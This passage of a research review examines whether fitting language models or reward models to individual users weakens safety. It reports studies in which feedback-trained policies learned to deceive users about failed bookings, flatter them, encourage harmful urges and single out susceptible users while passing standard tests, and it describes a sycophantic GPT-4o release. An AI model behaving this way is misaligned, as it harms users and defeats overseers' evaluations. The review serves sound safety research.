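| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The loss ranged from about 7 to 22 points, so a result from one starting model may not carry over to another. On jailbreak prompts, the refusal rate fell from 78.8% to 46.1% for Llama but rose slightly for Qwen and Gemma, which both started below 50%.

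The team's method for limiting the loss of safety, SaRFT, compares two versions of the starting model, one instructed to play the character and one also instructed to behave unsafely. If the unsafe version gives a training example a higher probability, the example counts as risky. Training then penalizes the policy for changing its behaviour on risky examples. This recovered much of the lost safety, and the models played their characters about as well as after ordinary training.

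Models trained on villainous characters lost more safety than models trained on other characters. If the amount of training was similar for each character, forgetting alone wouldn't explain this difference, so what the model learned about the character probably mattered too. The equivalent in personalized alignment would be a user whose preferences lead the policy to comply with more harmful requests.

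But fitting a model to a character differs from fitting one to a user. The models learned by imitating example dialogue rather than from choices between answers, and a villain's lines differ from ordinary speech far more than one user's favourite answers differ from another's. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model on the same amount of data from a mixture of characters, so their results show that a policy fitted to one character can lose many of its refusals, but not how much of that loss comes from training on a single character.

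### Studies that found no rise in toxicity

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, measured toxicity for individual PRISM users, and their results moved in the safer direction. They left the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone and compared seven ways of adjusting its output to a user's sensitivity to toxic language. One of them resembles P-DPO in that it learns from each user's choices. It adds a vector to the model's internal state:

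v = (direction shared by all users) + γ · g · (direction for this user)

The factor g lies between 0 and 1. It is small when the user's choices give little information about their preferences, and the model then relies mainly on the shared direction. The constant γ sets the overall weight of the personal part.

To evaluate a method, the team scored each new answer on six kinds of toxicity and compared it with the answer the user had liked best. The vector method reduced the average difference by 34.6%, and all seven methods reduced it by 28% to 47%. The largest reduction came from putting instructions and examples in the prompt, but that method was among the least personal and mostly made the text safer for everyone.

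Diaconescu and colleagues measure a user's sensitivity by averaging the toxicity of all the answers the user rated, giving more weight to those the user disliked. A weakness of this measure is that a user who gave every answer the same rating would still look sensitive if those answers happened to be toxic. The researchers describe the profiles as a proxy and not a definitive account of what users find harmful.

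A more basic limitation is that these methods are designed to control toxicity. They show that individual adjustment can make text less toxic, but not how safety changes when a policy learns someone's taste in length or tone without attention to safety. The same limitation applies to *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), which gives an image generator a small adapter that takes the user's safety preferences as input. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) trains separate policies with DPO and scores their answers for toxicity, but it fits the policies to demographic groups' toxicity ratings, not to individuals' general preferences.

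Training one policy to follow many different preferences does not necessarily raise toxicity either. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a policy called Janus on about 197,000 system messages, which are instructions for how a model should behave throughout a conversation. Each message described a different combination of preferences, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote a matching answer. Users of Janus state their preferences in the system message, so nobody has to train a model for each user.

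Lee and colleagues measured toxicity with 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead a model to produce offensive text. They took the most toxic continuation of each prompt and averaged the toxicity across prompts.

| Model | Average maximum toxicity | Probability of toxic text |
|---|---|---|
| Janus 7B | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
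| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.30 | 0.12 |

Janus was the least toxic of the three, but it wasn't compared with its starting model, the base version of Mistral 7B v0.2, so the result doesn't show how training on varied preferences changed its toxicity. Every system message also included a preference about harmlessness, and the training answers came from a model that already had safety training. A policy trained on one user's choices would normally lack both advantages.

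Lee and colleagues tested Janus for toxicity and social bias but did not test whether it refuses dangerous requests. They warn that accepting such flexible descriptions of what a user wants may make a policy easier to jailbreak.

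## Which users account for the decline

Dong and colleagues published how well their models predicted each of the eight PersonalLLM users, but they gave no safety score for any single user. The individual models for PersonalLLM scored 0.88 on safety, compared with 0.92 for the starting model. If 0.88 is an average over eight users, all eight models may have scored 0.88. It is also possible that seven stayed at 0.92 and one fell to 0.60:

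(7 × 0.92 + 0.60) / 8 = 0.88

A model that scores 0.88 gets about 89 of the 740 safety pairs wrong, and one that scores 0.60 gets about 296 wrong. Developers need a better training method if every model loses a little safety, but if one in eight loses a lot, they could test each finished model and withhold the bad ones.

One user is unlikely to explain the larger loss on P-SOUPS, where the six individual models averaged 0.82. If five of them had stayed at 0.92, the sixth would have scored 0.32, which is much worse than guessing. If no model did worse than guessing, at least two of the six must have become less safe.

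The TL;DR average could also hide a decline for one annotator. Dong and colleagues report an average of 0.93, which could come from four annotators' models scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.85. So the result doesn't show that fitting a model to each of the five annotators was harmless. They presumably calculated the averages from separate scores, which they could publish without any new training.

### The user who disagreed with the majority

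The table shows the percentage of each PersonalLLM user's choices that three kinds of reward model predicted correctly. The last column gives the difference in accuracy between the individual model and the starting model, in percentage points.

| User | Starting model | Pooled | Individual | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.87 | +22 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.80 | +18 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.77 | +7 |
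| 4 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.89 | +29 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.89 | +26 |
| 7 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.73 | +12 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.71 | +31 |

User 8 is the dataset's only minority user and agreed with the majority vote on 33% of pairs. Pooled training made predictions for this user worse, while an individual model made them much better. Dong and colleagues regard protecting such users as a crucial function of personalization, but methods that learn from everyone's data don't always protect them. Li and colleagues' personalized reward model did better than the individual models for most users, but it predicted only 57% of user 8's choices.

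If the safety loss depended on how much the starting model had to learn about each user, several users would share it. The model had the most to learn about user 8, but users 5 and 6 gained almost as much from individual models, and neither is a minority user.

The table is only a rough guide, because the individual models that Dong and colleagues tested for safety fit their users less closely than the models in the table did.

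Disagreeing with the majority is not evidence that a user prefers unsafe answers. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, and in 20 of them the majority prefers a safe answer to a harmful one. A user could choose the safe answer all 20 times, side with the majority on 310 of the other 980 pairs, and have the same agreement rate as user 8. Another user could choose the harmful answer all 20 times and still agree with the majority on 93% of all pairs, the highest rate in PersonalLLM.

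PersonalLLM probably contains few choices between safe and harmful answers, because Zollo and colleagues generated the answers with models that they expected to differ little in toxicity. Most of user 8's disagreements must then be about something other than safety.

The pooled model's results also count against blaming user 8 for the decline. Pooled training moved the model away from this user's preferences, since it predicted 35% of their choices afterward, down from 40%. Yet safety fell by 9 points, more than twice the average loss of the individual models. User 8's choices were still in the pooled data and may have reduced safety by conflicting with the other users' choices, but a model can evidently lose safety on this dataset without adopting user 8's preferences.

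### How safe are the reward models that act as users?

Each PersonalLLM user is a published reward model, so researchers can test the users for safety, which would be much harder with people. Zollo and colleagues chose their ten reward models for strong performance on RewardBench, which Dong and colleagues also used, so most of the users are unlikely to prefer harmful answers. However, a model can score high overall and still be weak on safety, and Zollo and colleagues don't list separate safety scores.

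The Peking University cost model is a special case because it gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. Using its raw output as a reward would therefore reverse its rankings. If it ranks 80% of safety pairs correctly when low cost counts as good, it would rank only 20% correctly as a reward model, so a cost model that is better at recognizing harm would be a less safe user.

A user like this would probably disagree with ordinary reward models often, so user 8 could plausibly be the cost model. This is only a guess, because Dong and colleagues don't name their eight reward models, and any reward model that ranks answers unusually could have produced the same disagreement. When both answers are harmless, the cost model's ranking may also depend on small differences that have little to do with danger.

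Even if we knew each user's safety score, we couldn't infer the safety score of the individual model fitted to that user. The individual model learns from the user's choices on PersonalLLM's prompts, not from their rankings of the safety pairs. A reward model that ranks dangerous answers badly may show little sign of it when choosing between two recipes. Conversely, an individual model could become less safe through forgetting, even while learning from a perfectly safe user.

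Comparing the two sets of scores could still help explain the decline. If the individual models fitted to the least safe users lost the most safety, they probably learned to be less safe from those users. If all eight lost about the same amount, forgetting would be the more likely cause.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Policies provide better evidence that a small group of users can be responsible for harmful behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models in four settings to please simulated users who sometimes rewarded harmful answers.

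| Setting | Situation | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user describes a harmful urge, such as gambling, drug use or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | A user wants to book something, but the booking tool fails | Pretend the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Action advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | Play down the risks, so that more users go ahead |
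| Political questions | A question reveals the user's political views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The training repeated the following steps.

1. The policy talks to simulated users. Each conversation begins with a different situation, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in advance.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates the policy's answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest play no part in training.
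4. One pass of training on these examples produces a new policy, which holds the next round of conversations.

The last step used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a training method that needs only single answers marked as liked or disliked, rather than pairs of answers compared with each other. This suits chat services, where a user typically sees one answer and may click thumbs up or down.

KTO uses the same kind of reward, r, as DPO. Instead of comparing the rewards of two answers, it compares one answer's reward with a baseline z, which is roughly the average reward of the policy's own answers. Leaving aside the weights that balance the two kinds of feedback, the losses are

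liked answer: 1 − σ(r − z)

disliked answer: 1 − σ(z − r)

For an answer with a reward of 1.0 and a baseline of 0.2, the loss is 0.31 if the user liked it and 0.69 if the user disliked it. Training therefore makes liked answers more likely and disliked ones less likely. Repeating the process matters because the policy gets feedback on its latest behaviour each time. If a slightly more flattering answer gets a thumbs up in one round, the policy can produce a still more flattering one in the next and be rewarded for it.

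The starting model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, had safety training and behaved acceptably in nearly all conversations, except some in the action-advice setting. Harmful behaviour nevertheless appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In one conversation, the trained policy encouraged a pharmacist with a gambling problem to take medication from work and sell it. Williams and colleagues saw similar results with three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

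Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic. The booking tool always fails, and users in the action-advice setting have a good experience if they take the harmful action, which raises their later ratings. The experiments show that this kind of training can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often it would do so in a real service.

### When only 2% of users reward harm

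In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues then divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, whom they call "gameable", gave good ratings to answers that endorsed a harmful urge. The other users gave better ratings to sound advice. The policy could read a short profile of each user, which suggested when a susceptible user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot.

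Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. So few users may have had this effect partly because only the best-rated 6.25% of conversations counted as positive examples (thumbs up). If all conversations were ranked together, as in the published description of the algorithm, susceptible users could have supplied up to 32% of those examples (2 / 6.25).

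In follow-up experiments with equal numbers of susceptible and non-susceptible users, Williams and colleagues removed any mention of gullibility from the user profiles. Instead, the profiles suggested that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The policy still learned to target the susceptible users, and did so faster than when the profiles mentioned gullibility. Describing users as gullible may have made the original policy behave more cautiously with them.

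In another version, the two groups had no profiles and began with identical messages, so the policy had to infer from the rest of the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others. Some of the less susceptible users therefore received harmful advice because of what the susceptible users had rewarded.

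Williams and colleagues trained one policy for all users, so their experiments don't measure the effect of fitting a model to each user. They expect the problem to get worse if each user has a separate adapter (a small set of extra weights, as in LoRA), but they didn't test this. With separate adapters, a model could adjust to a susceptible user without first having to distinguish them from other users, but one user's feedback would no longer affect the advice that others receive.

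Later studies support parts of this account without repeating the experiment. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' study also rewarded sycophancy. However, the researchers trained their policies once on stored ratings instead of repeatedly on new feedback, and they did not look for a small group of participants who rewarded harmful answers. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* reports the increase in harmful compliance among agents with memory as an average over ten user roles, so one or two roles could account for much of it.

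### Why ordinary tests missed the harm

Williams and colleagues gave the trained policies two tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. The first sycophancy test has 1,070 quiz questions and checks whether a policy changes its answer when the user suggests one. The second asks for feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions, and checks whether the feedback is kinder when the user claims to like the work or to have written it. In the toxicity test, the policies completed 400 sentence openings 25 times each, and Perspective API scored the completions.

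The scores often changed little or not at all, even when every user in training rewarded harmful behaviour. When 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained policy's scores were no different from the starting model's.

The tests probably missed the problem because they didn't include the situations, or the signs of a susceptible user, that set off the harmful behaviour. A less likely explanation is that the policies misbehaved only in conversations almost identical to those in training, since the behaviour carried over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, a policy trained on action advice consistently lied about failed bookings.

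Averages make a small group even harder to detect. If only 2% of users receive harmful advice, a test on 500 randomly chosen users would find about ten cases, but a test without user profiles might find none. In a larger version of Dong and colleagues' experiment, if 49 individual reward models scored 0.92 and one scored 0.50, the average would be 0.912, a drop smaller than the sampling error of a single model's score.

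Reading the policy's reasoning did not reliably expose the problem either. Williams and colleagues had a policy trained with 10% susceptible users write out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. It was sometimes openly manipulative, but such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

### Mixed results from the remedies

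Williams and colleagues first tried adding general safety data to each round of training. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the policy's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the added data was working.

The second remedy was to filter the feedback. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, removing anything rated above 2. In a fourth version, they kept the harmful conversations but used them as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version worked best in every setting.

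In booking assistance, filtering stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking. It might ask whether they wanted to travel in such bad weather. GPT-4o-mini often failed to recognize this as deceptive, although its instructions explained that users couldn't see the booking errors.

The filter detected harm better in therapy talk and political questions, where the conversations it let through were much less harmful than the policy's typical output. The policy still learned some harmful behaviour from these borderline cases, so removing the worst examples may not be enough if the remaining ones encourage the same behaviour.

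Cai and colleagues suggested using a shared safety model to filter answers. This might work better than filtering training data because it would also apply after training, but it would still miss manipulation too subtle for the model to recognize.

### Policies trained on different groups' ratings

Williams and colleagues decided in advance which simulated users would reward harm. With real people, researchers can only compare the models that result from different people's feedback. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* makes this comparison across demographic groups. Its 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, each rated five answers to questions related to gender. They rated the answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness (recognizing and considering the user's feelings). The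 answers came from a model without safety filtering, so some were very offensive.

Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving an answer a higher toxicity rating, after accounting for country, age, politics and ethnicity. The researchers then trained separate policies on women's and men's toxicity ratings, using DPO and equal numbers of ratings. They repeated this with seven starting models of 1 to 14 billion parameters and had GPT-4o-mini score the new answers for toxicity from 0 to 1.

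Policies trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's (p = 0.002). This difference was about a seventh as large as the effect of training on everyone's toxicity ratings, which lowered the score by 0.242 relative to the untrained models.

The researchers compared political and ethnic groups in the same way, but trained those policies on ratings of emotional awareness.

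| Groups compared | Training ratings | Difference in the trained quality | Difference in the other quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 | Not detectable |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | Not detectable |
| White minus Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | Not detectable |

The study found differences in emotional awareness, which is not a measure of safety, but it did not detect more toxicity in policies trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings than in those trained on liberal or White participants' ratings.

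In all three comparisons, the group that judged the original answers more favourably produced the policy with the worse score. Men saw less toxicity in the answers, and conservative and Black participants saw more emotional awareness. When people find fewer faults in the training answers, their ratings may change a policy less. If so, the differences reflect how strictly people rated rather than a preference for harmful answers.

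All seven starting models were "uncensored" versions or models whose refusals had been deliberately disabled, so they had little safety training to lose, and none of these results is a decline from a safe model. The policies trained on men's ratings probably also became less toxic, but by a smaller amount. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings reduced toxicity by about 0.15, even though it used no toxicity ratings. Dong and colleagues began with a safe model and mostly saw the opposite, so the starting model may affect the direction of the change as well as its size.

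Ratings varied greatly within each group. The researchers measured agreement on toxicity with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. With so much disagreement, a small average difference between women and men is a poor guide to which of two particular people would produce a safer model. Each person also gave only five toxicity ratings, far too few to train a model for that person alone.

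The study also tested what happens when training ignores dissenting raters. Toxicity fell by 0.242 when training kept every rating, by 0.158 when it used the majority's rating, and by 0.039 when it kept only unanimous ratings. Dissenting raters therefore did not seem to make the policies less safe. The comparison isn't entirely fair because the stricter rules also left fewer examples to train on.

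### Tracing a safety loss to a person

Individual reward models should make it easier to identify the users behind a decline than a shared policy or one trained on a group. Each individual model applies one user's preferences to every prompt, so a standard safety test can reveal a problem without any information about the user. Researchers only have to report each model's score separately. A service with a million users would need a million tests, but each test only requires scoring 740 pairs of existing answers.

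With a shared policy, testers have to find the cue that makes it behave differently towards some users, which would be hard if the cue were something like a favourite colour. Finding the cue would identify a type of user, but not necessarily the people whose feedback caused the problem. When a policy is trained on a demographic group, problems can't be traced to individuals, because the group's ratings are pooled before training.

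The studies give more reason to examine what users reward than how unusual their preferences are. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful behaviour resulted from high ratings for harmful answers. Most of Dong and colleagues' users had probably judged few or no harmful answers, and it is unclear whether these users' models differed much in safety. The six P-SOUPS users would make a good test case because their preferences are known exactly and include direct opposites, such as thorough and concise answers.

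## How the result depends on the test set

Dong and colleagues' individual reward models for P-SOUPS users scored 0.82 on safety, down from 0.92 for the starting model. The score combines tests where the correct answer refuses a harmful request with tests where the correct answer helps with a harmless request that sounds harmful. A reward model that learns to score refusals lower does worse on the first kind and better on the second, so much of the change can cancel out in the combined score.

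### Two kinds of pair in one score

Lambert and colleagues built the safety part of RewardBench from five subsets.

| Subset | Pairs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals Dangerous | 100 | Refuses |
| Refusals Offensive | 100 | Refuses |
| XSTest Should Refuse | 154 | Refuses |
| Do Not Answer | 136 | Refuses |
| XSTest Should Respond | 250 | Helps |

The two XSTest subsets come from an earlier collection of prompts, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes as harmless prompts that sound dangerous, paired with unsafe lookalikes. A cautious model might wrongly refuse a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

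Every pair counts equally, so the safety score is

(490 · accuracy on harmful requests + 250 · accuracy on harmless ones) / 740

Suppose a starting model correctly ranks 460 of the 490 harmful-request pairs and 221 of the 250 harmless-request pairs, for a score of 0.92. The table shows three ways fine-tuning could lower that score to 0.82.

| Reward model | Harmful requests correct | Harmless requests correct | Safety score |
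|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 460 (94%) | 221 (88%) | 0.92 |
| Comes to dislike refusals | 360 (73%) | 247 (99%) | 0.82 |
| Becomes less accurate on both | 411 (84%) | 196 (78%) | 0.82 |
| Comes to like refusals | 490 (100%) | 117 (47%) | 0.82 |

The model that penalizes refusals now makes 130 errors on harmful requests instead of 30. Its accuracy on these requests has fallen by 20 points, twice the fall in its total accuracy. A model that ranked every refusal below the other response would get all 490 harmful-request pairs wrong and still score 0.34 overall. The last model in the table has become safer in the ordinary sense, although users would find it annoying as an assistant.

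A score of 0.82 is therefore compatible with any accuracy on harmful requests from 73% to 100%. For the starting model's score of 0.92, the range is 88% to 100%. Because the ranges overlap, the published totals don't prove that the individual models for P-SOUPS users became worse at ranking refusals of harmful requests. They probably did, since a model would have to change in an unusual way to lose accuracy only on the harmless questions, but the totals don't show how much worse they became.

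Averaging over users can also hide differences between their models. If the model for the P-SOUPS user who wants thorough answers scored refusals low, and the model for the user who wants concise answers scored them high, both could score 0.82 for opposite reasons. The flat TL;DR result could conceal a change too. If the starting model had the split in the table, its score could rise to 0.93 through 29 more correct answers on harmless requests and 22 fewer on harmful ones.

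One-sided changes occur in practice. Lambert and colleagues tested two versions of the chat model Zephyr 7B, alpha and beta, that differ only in how the developers filtered the preference data. Accuracy on harmful requests was 66% for alpha and 49% for beta, while accuracy on harmless ones was about 97% for both. Lambert and colleagues attribute the gap to the removal of refusals from the training data. When every pair counts equally, overall accuracy differs by 11 points, compared with 17 on harmful requests alone.

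Dong and colleagues could settle the matter for their own models by publishing the five subset scores, which RewardBench's software calculates before combining them.

### Swapped weights

Until 9 September 2024, the software swapped the sizes of two subsets when it combined them into the score. It counted XSTest Should Refuse as 250 pairs and XSTest Should Respond as 154. As a result, harmful requests made up 79% of the score instead of 66%. The developer account natolambert corrected the two numbers in *Update src/constants.py*.

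The averages in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 tables match the swapped weights. Recalculating them from the subset scores changes some comparisons completely.

| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Published score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat | 77.6% | 16.8% | 66.1 | 57.0 |
| Matter 0.1 7B boost | 58.4% | 96.8% | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| Beaver 7B cost model | 93.1% | 35.2% | 81.8 | 73.5 |
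| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 60.6% | 97.2% | 69.2 | 73.0 |

The first two models look equally safe in the published table but are 14 points apart with the correct weights. The last two look 13 points apart in the table, but correcting the weights makes their scores almost equal. In both pairs, one model tends to prefer refusals and the other tends to prefer compliance, so which one scores higher depends mostly on the weight given to each kind of request.

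Dong and colleagues published in 2025, so they probably used the corrected weights. If they used an older copy of the software, their scores would depend more on harmful requests and less on needless refusals, and would not be quite comparable with newer results.

### The simulated users' own scores

The same tables include all ten reward models that Zollo and colleagues used to simulate people in PersonalLLM. Their safety varies far more than would be expected of models chosen for strong overall performance. The totals below use the corrected weights.

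| Reward model acting as a user | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 85.5% | 89.2% | 86.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 83.5% | 92.0% | 86.4 |
| Mistral-7B Unified-Feedback | 84.7% | 86.4% | 85.3 |
| Mistral-RM-for-RAFT | 83.3% | 88.4% | 85.0 |
| DeBERTa v3 large | 72.2% | 83.2% | 75.9 |
| Beaver 7B cost model | 93.1% | 35.2% | 73.5 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 59.8% | 69.6% | 63.1 |
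| RM-Gemma-7B | 39.4% | 94.0% | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 52.0% | 59.2% | 54.4 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 28.4% | 92.0% | 49.9 |

The two Gemma models usually score the harmful answer above the refusal. The smaller one scores the refusal higher on only 7 of the 100 dangerous requests. If Dong and colleagues included these models, at least one of their simulated users favoured compliance with harmful requests.

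The cost model's raw output rises with harm, yet it ranks the refusal higher in 99 of the 100 dangerous pairs, so Lambert and colleagues must have reversed its sign. With the sign unchanged, this simulated user would get only about 7% of the harmful-request pairs right.

None of the ten users scores as high as the starting model's 0.92. An individual model that imitated its user perfectly, even on the safety pairs, would lose at least 5 points. The average over eight such models would be between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on which eight users Dong and colleagues chose and on the sign of the cost model. Their individual models for PersonalLLM scored 0.88, so they kept most of the starting model's safety rankings and adopted few of their users'. Training them longer, or on more dangerous requests, might change that.

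Part of the 4-point safety decline on PersonalLLM could be successful personalization to users who were less safe than the starting model. That explanation does not apply to P-SOUPS, where users' instructions have nothing to do with harm.

### What newer reward-model tests changed

RewardBench 2 has 450 safety prompts, drawn from an existing collection called CoCoNot. Malik and colleagues also changed the format. Each prompt now comes with one refusal and three answers that comply, and the reward model is correct only if it ranks the refusal above all three, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The researchers checked every example by hand and tried to avoid requests on which reasonable users might disagree about the right response.

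The new format makes a bias against refusals much easier to see. If a reward model ranks a refusal above a single harmful answer with probability p, and the three comparisons are independent, it gets p³ of the prompts right. The starting model in the worked example (p = 0.94) would score 0.83. The model that developed a bias against refusals would score 0.40, and the model that became less accurate on both kinds of request would score 0.59. The comparisons are not actually independent, so the differences would be smaller, but the last two models would no longer tie.

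Nothing in this safety section penalizes needless refusals. If every prompt pairs one refusal with three compliant answers, a reward model that always prefers refusals gets a perfect score. The fourth model in the worked example would appear to have improved from 0.83 to 1.00. To measure how individual fitting affects safety, a researcher would need both prompts that should be refused and prompts that should be answered, with separate scores for each.

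Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The safety questions aren't the hard part, since the leading models in Malik and colleagues' table score between 88% and 97% on them.

Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two versions of the test had a correlation of 0.97, so the rankings changed little. The correlation was weaker for models from other developers, possibly because some had tuned their models to the original test. Both versions remain in use. *Beyond Rubrics*, a June 2026 paper on automated judges, reports results on both, but leaves out one section of the newer test that didn't suit its method.

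Safety scores also vary for reasons unrelated to personalization. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of similar size on two general-purpose preference datasets, neither of which came from a single user. Switching datasets changed the RewardBench 2 safety score by 5 to 9 points for every base model. The tests differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the individual models' losses of 4 and 10 points are not unusual in size for a change of training data.

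Another benchmark, RM-Bench, measures whether a reward model detects subtle changes in content without being biased by style, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). It reuses RewardBench's prompts with answers that vary in style and length, so it would suit models fitted to P-SOUPS users, who differ only in the style and level of detail they want. If a model's safety errors appeared mainly when the harmful answer was in its user's preferred style, a learned preference for that style would explain them better than forgetting would.

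Dong and colleagues' safety scores come from the original RewardBench, and these newer tests could give a different picture of the same models.

### How well the scores predict trained policies

A reward model's test score does not always indicate how well an assistant trained with it will perform. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the best reward models, higher RewardBench scores tended to go with worse performance by the policies trained with them. The paper's own benchmark, PPE, has 18,593 prompts compared with RewardBench's 2,985, and the researchers checked it against the results of actual training.

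In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, accuracy mattered little once a reward model was decent. Policies trained with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 overall on RewardBench 2 were of similar quality. Other reward-model benchmarks also predicted the PPO results poorly.

A 10-point fall in safety could still matter, because general performance is an average over many tasks, while even a rare harmful answer can be serious. A policy might also do equally well on mathematics under two reward models but refuse different requests. Given these results, points on a reward-model test can't be converted into an expected number of harmful answers. Such a conversion is even less reliable for individual users, because the accuracy of personalized reward models is only weakly linked to the text they guide.

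### Why two tests of personalized assistants disagree

Two 2026 benchmarks avoid this problem by testing assistants' answers directly. Each compares a language model with and without information about the user, but doesn't train the model on that user. The information made assistants less safe on one benchmark and safer on the other.

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* introduces PS-Bench, which takes harmful requests from five existing safety tests. The user's history consists of ordinary conversations about work, hobbies and plans, and the assistant can retrieve three memories from it for each request. An automatic judge counts an answer as harmful if it accepts the premise of the request, follows the instruction and gives details that could help someone cause harm.

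The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer. The last column covers five different memory systems.

| Language model | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

The researchers call the cause "intent legitimation," meaning that the model uses a harmless memory to infer an innocent reason for a harmful request. In one example, an assistant that knew its user liked hiking treated a dangerous request as a question about campfires and gave detailed instructions.

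To test this explanation, the researchers added conversations about one theme, such as loneliness or money trouble, while keeping the harmful requests the same. Harmful answers increased mainly when the theme matched the subject of the request. For other subjects, the rate stayed about the same or fell, so a longer prompt alone probably doesn't explain the increase.

Jia, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CASTLE*, study advice to students. Their benchmark has 92,908 scenarios in Chinese and English, each consisting of a question and a profile with details such as age, personality and emotional state. In one condition the model sees only the question, and in the other it also sees the profile. Language models then rate the answer from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

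- Risk sensitivity, or whether the answer recognizes a hidden psychological or learning risk
- Emotional empathy, or whether it responds to the student's emotional state
- Student alignment, or whether it suits the student's personality and stage of learning

The safety score is the average of the three. Without the profile, all 18 models averaged below 2.5. Jia and colleagues report that adding the profile made answers safer and more empathetic.

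Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. PS-Bench's requests are harmful whoever makes them, so a model needs no information about the user to refuse correctly. Extra information can easily make a harmful request seem justified, but it rarely gives a reason for more caution. CASTLE's questions often look harmless, and the danger comes from the student's circumstances. A reassuring reply about exam stress may help most students but harm one who is close to dropping out. A model without the student's profile can't distinguish between these cases.

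Differences in how the benchmarks define safety widen the gap between their results. PS-Bench judges whether an answer could facilitate harm and gives no credit for suiting the user. In CASTLE, two of the three ratings directly reward answers that reflect the student's state or characteristics. Suppose a model scores 2 on all three ratings without the profile. If the profile raises empathy and alignment to 3.5 but leaves risk sensitivity at 2, the safety score rises from 2.0 to 3.0 even though the model is no better at detecting danger.

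PENGUIN, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses a third definition, in which safety depends on the user's background. It appears to be the evaluation Luo and colleagues cite, in which information about the user raised safety scores. That agrees with CASTLE's result, but Jia and colleagues based their three ratings on PENGUIN, narrowing the subject to education, so the two results are not fully independent evidence.

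For example, an assistant might know that a user is short of money. If the user asks how to open a credit card in a stranger's name, that memory might make the assistant more sympathetic and more likely to help, which would count as a loss of safety on PS-Bench. If the same user asks whether to put this month's rent into a single stock, the memory could lead the assistant to give a useful warning, which would improve a PENGUIN-style score. The same memory could therefore make the assistant less safe by one definition and safer by the other.

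An individual reward model could, in principle, show the same split. It might rank a harmful answer too high on RewardBench, which is closer to PS-Bench, but still choose cautious advice for its own user more reliably than the starting model does.

### A change that standard evaluations missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that had passed its usual tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was overly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on Friday, 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

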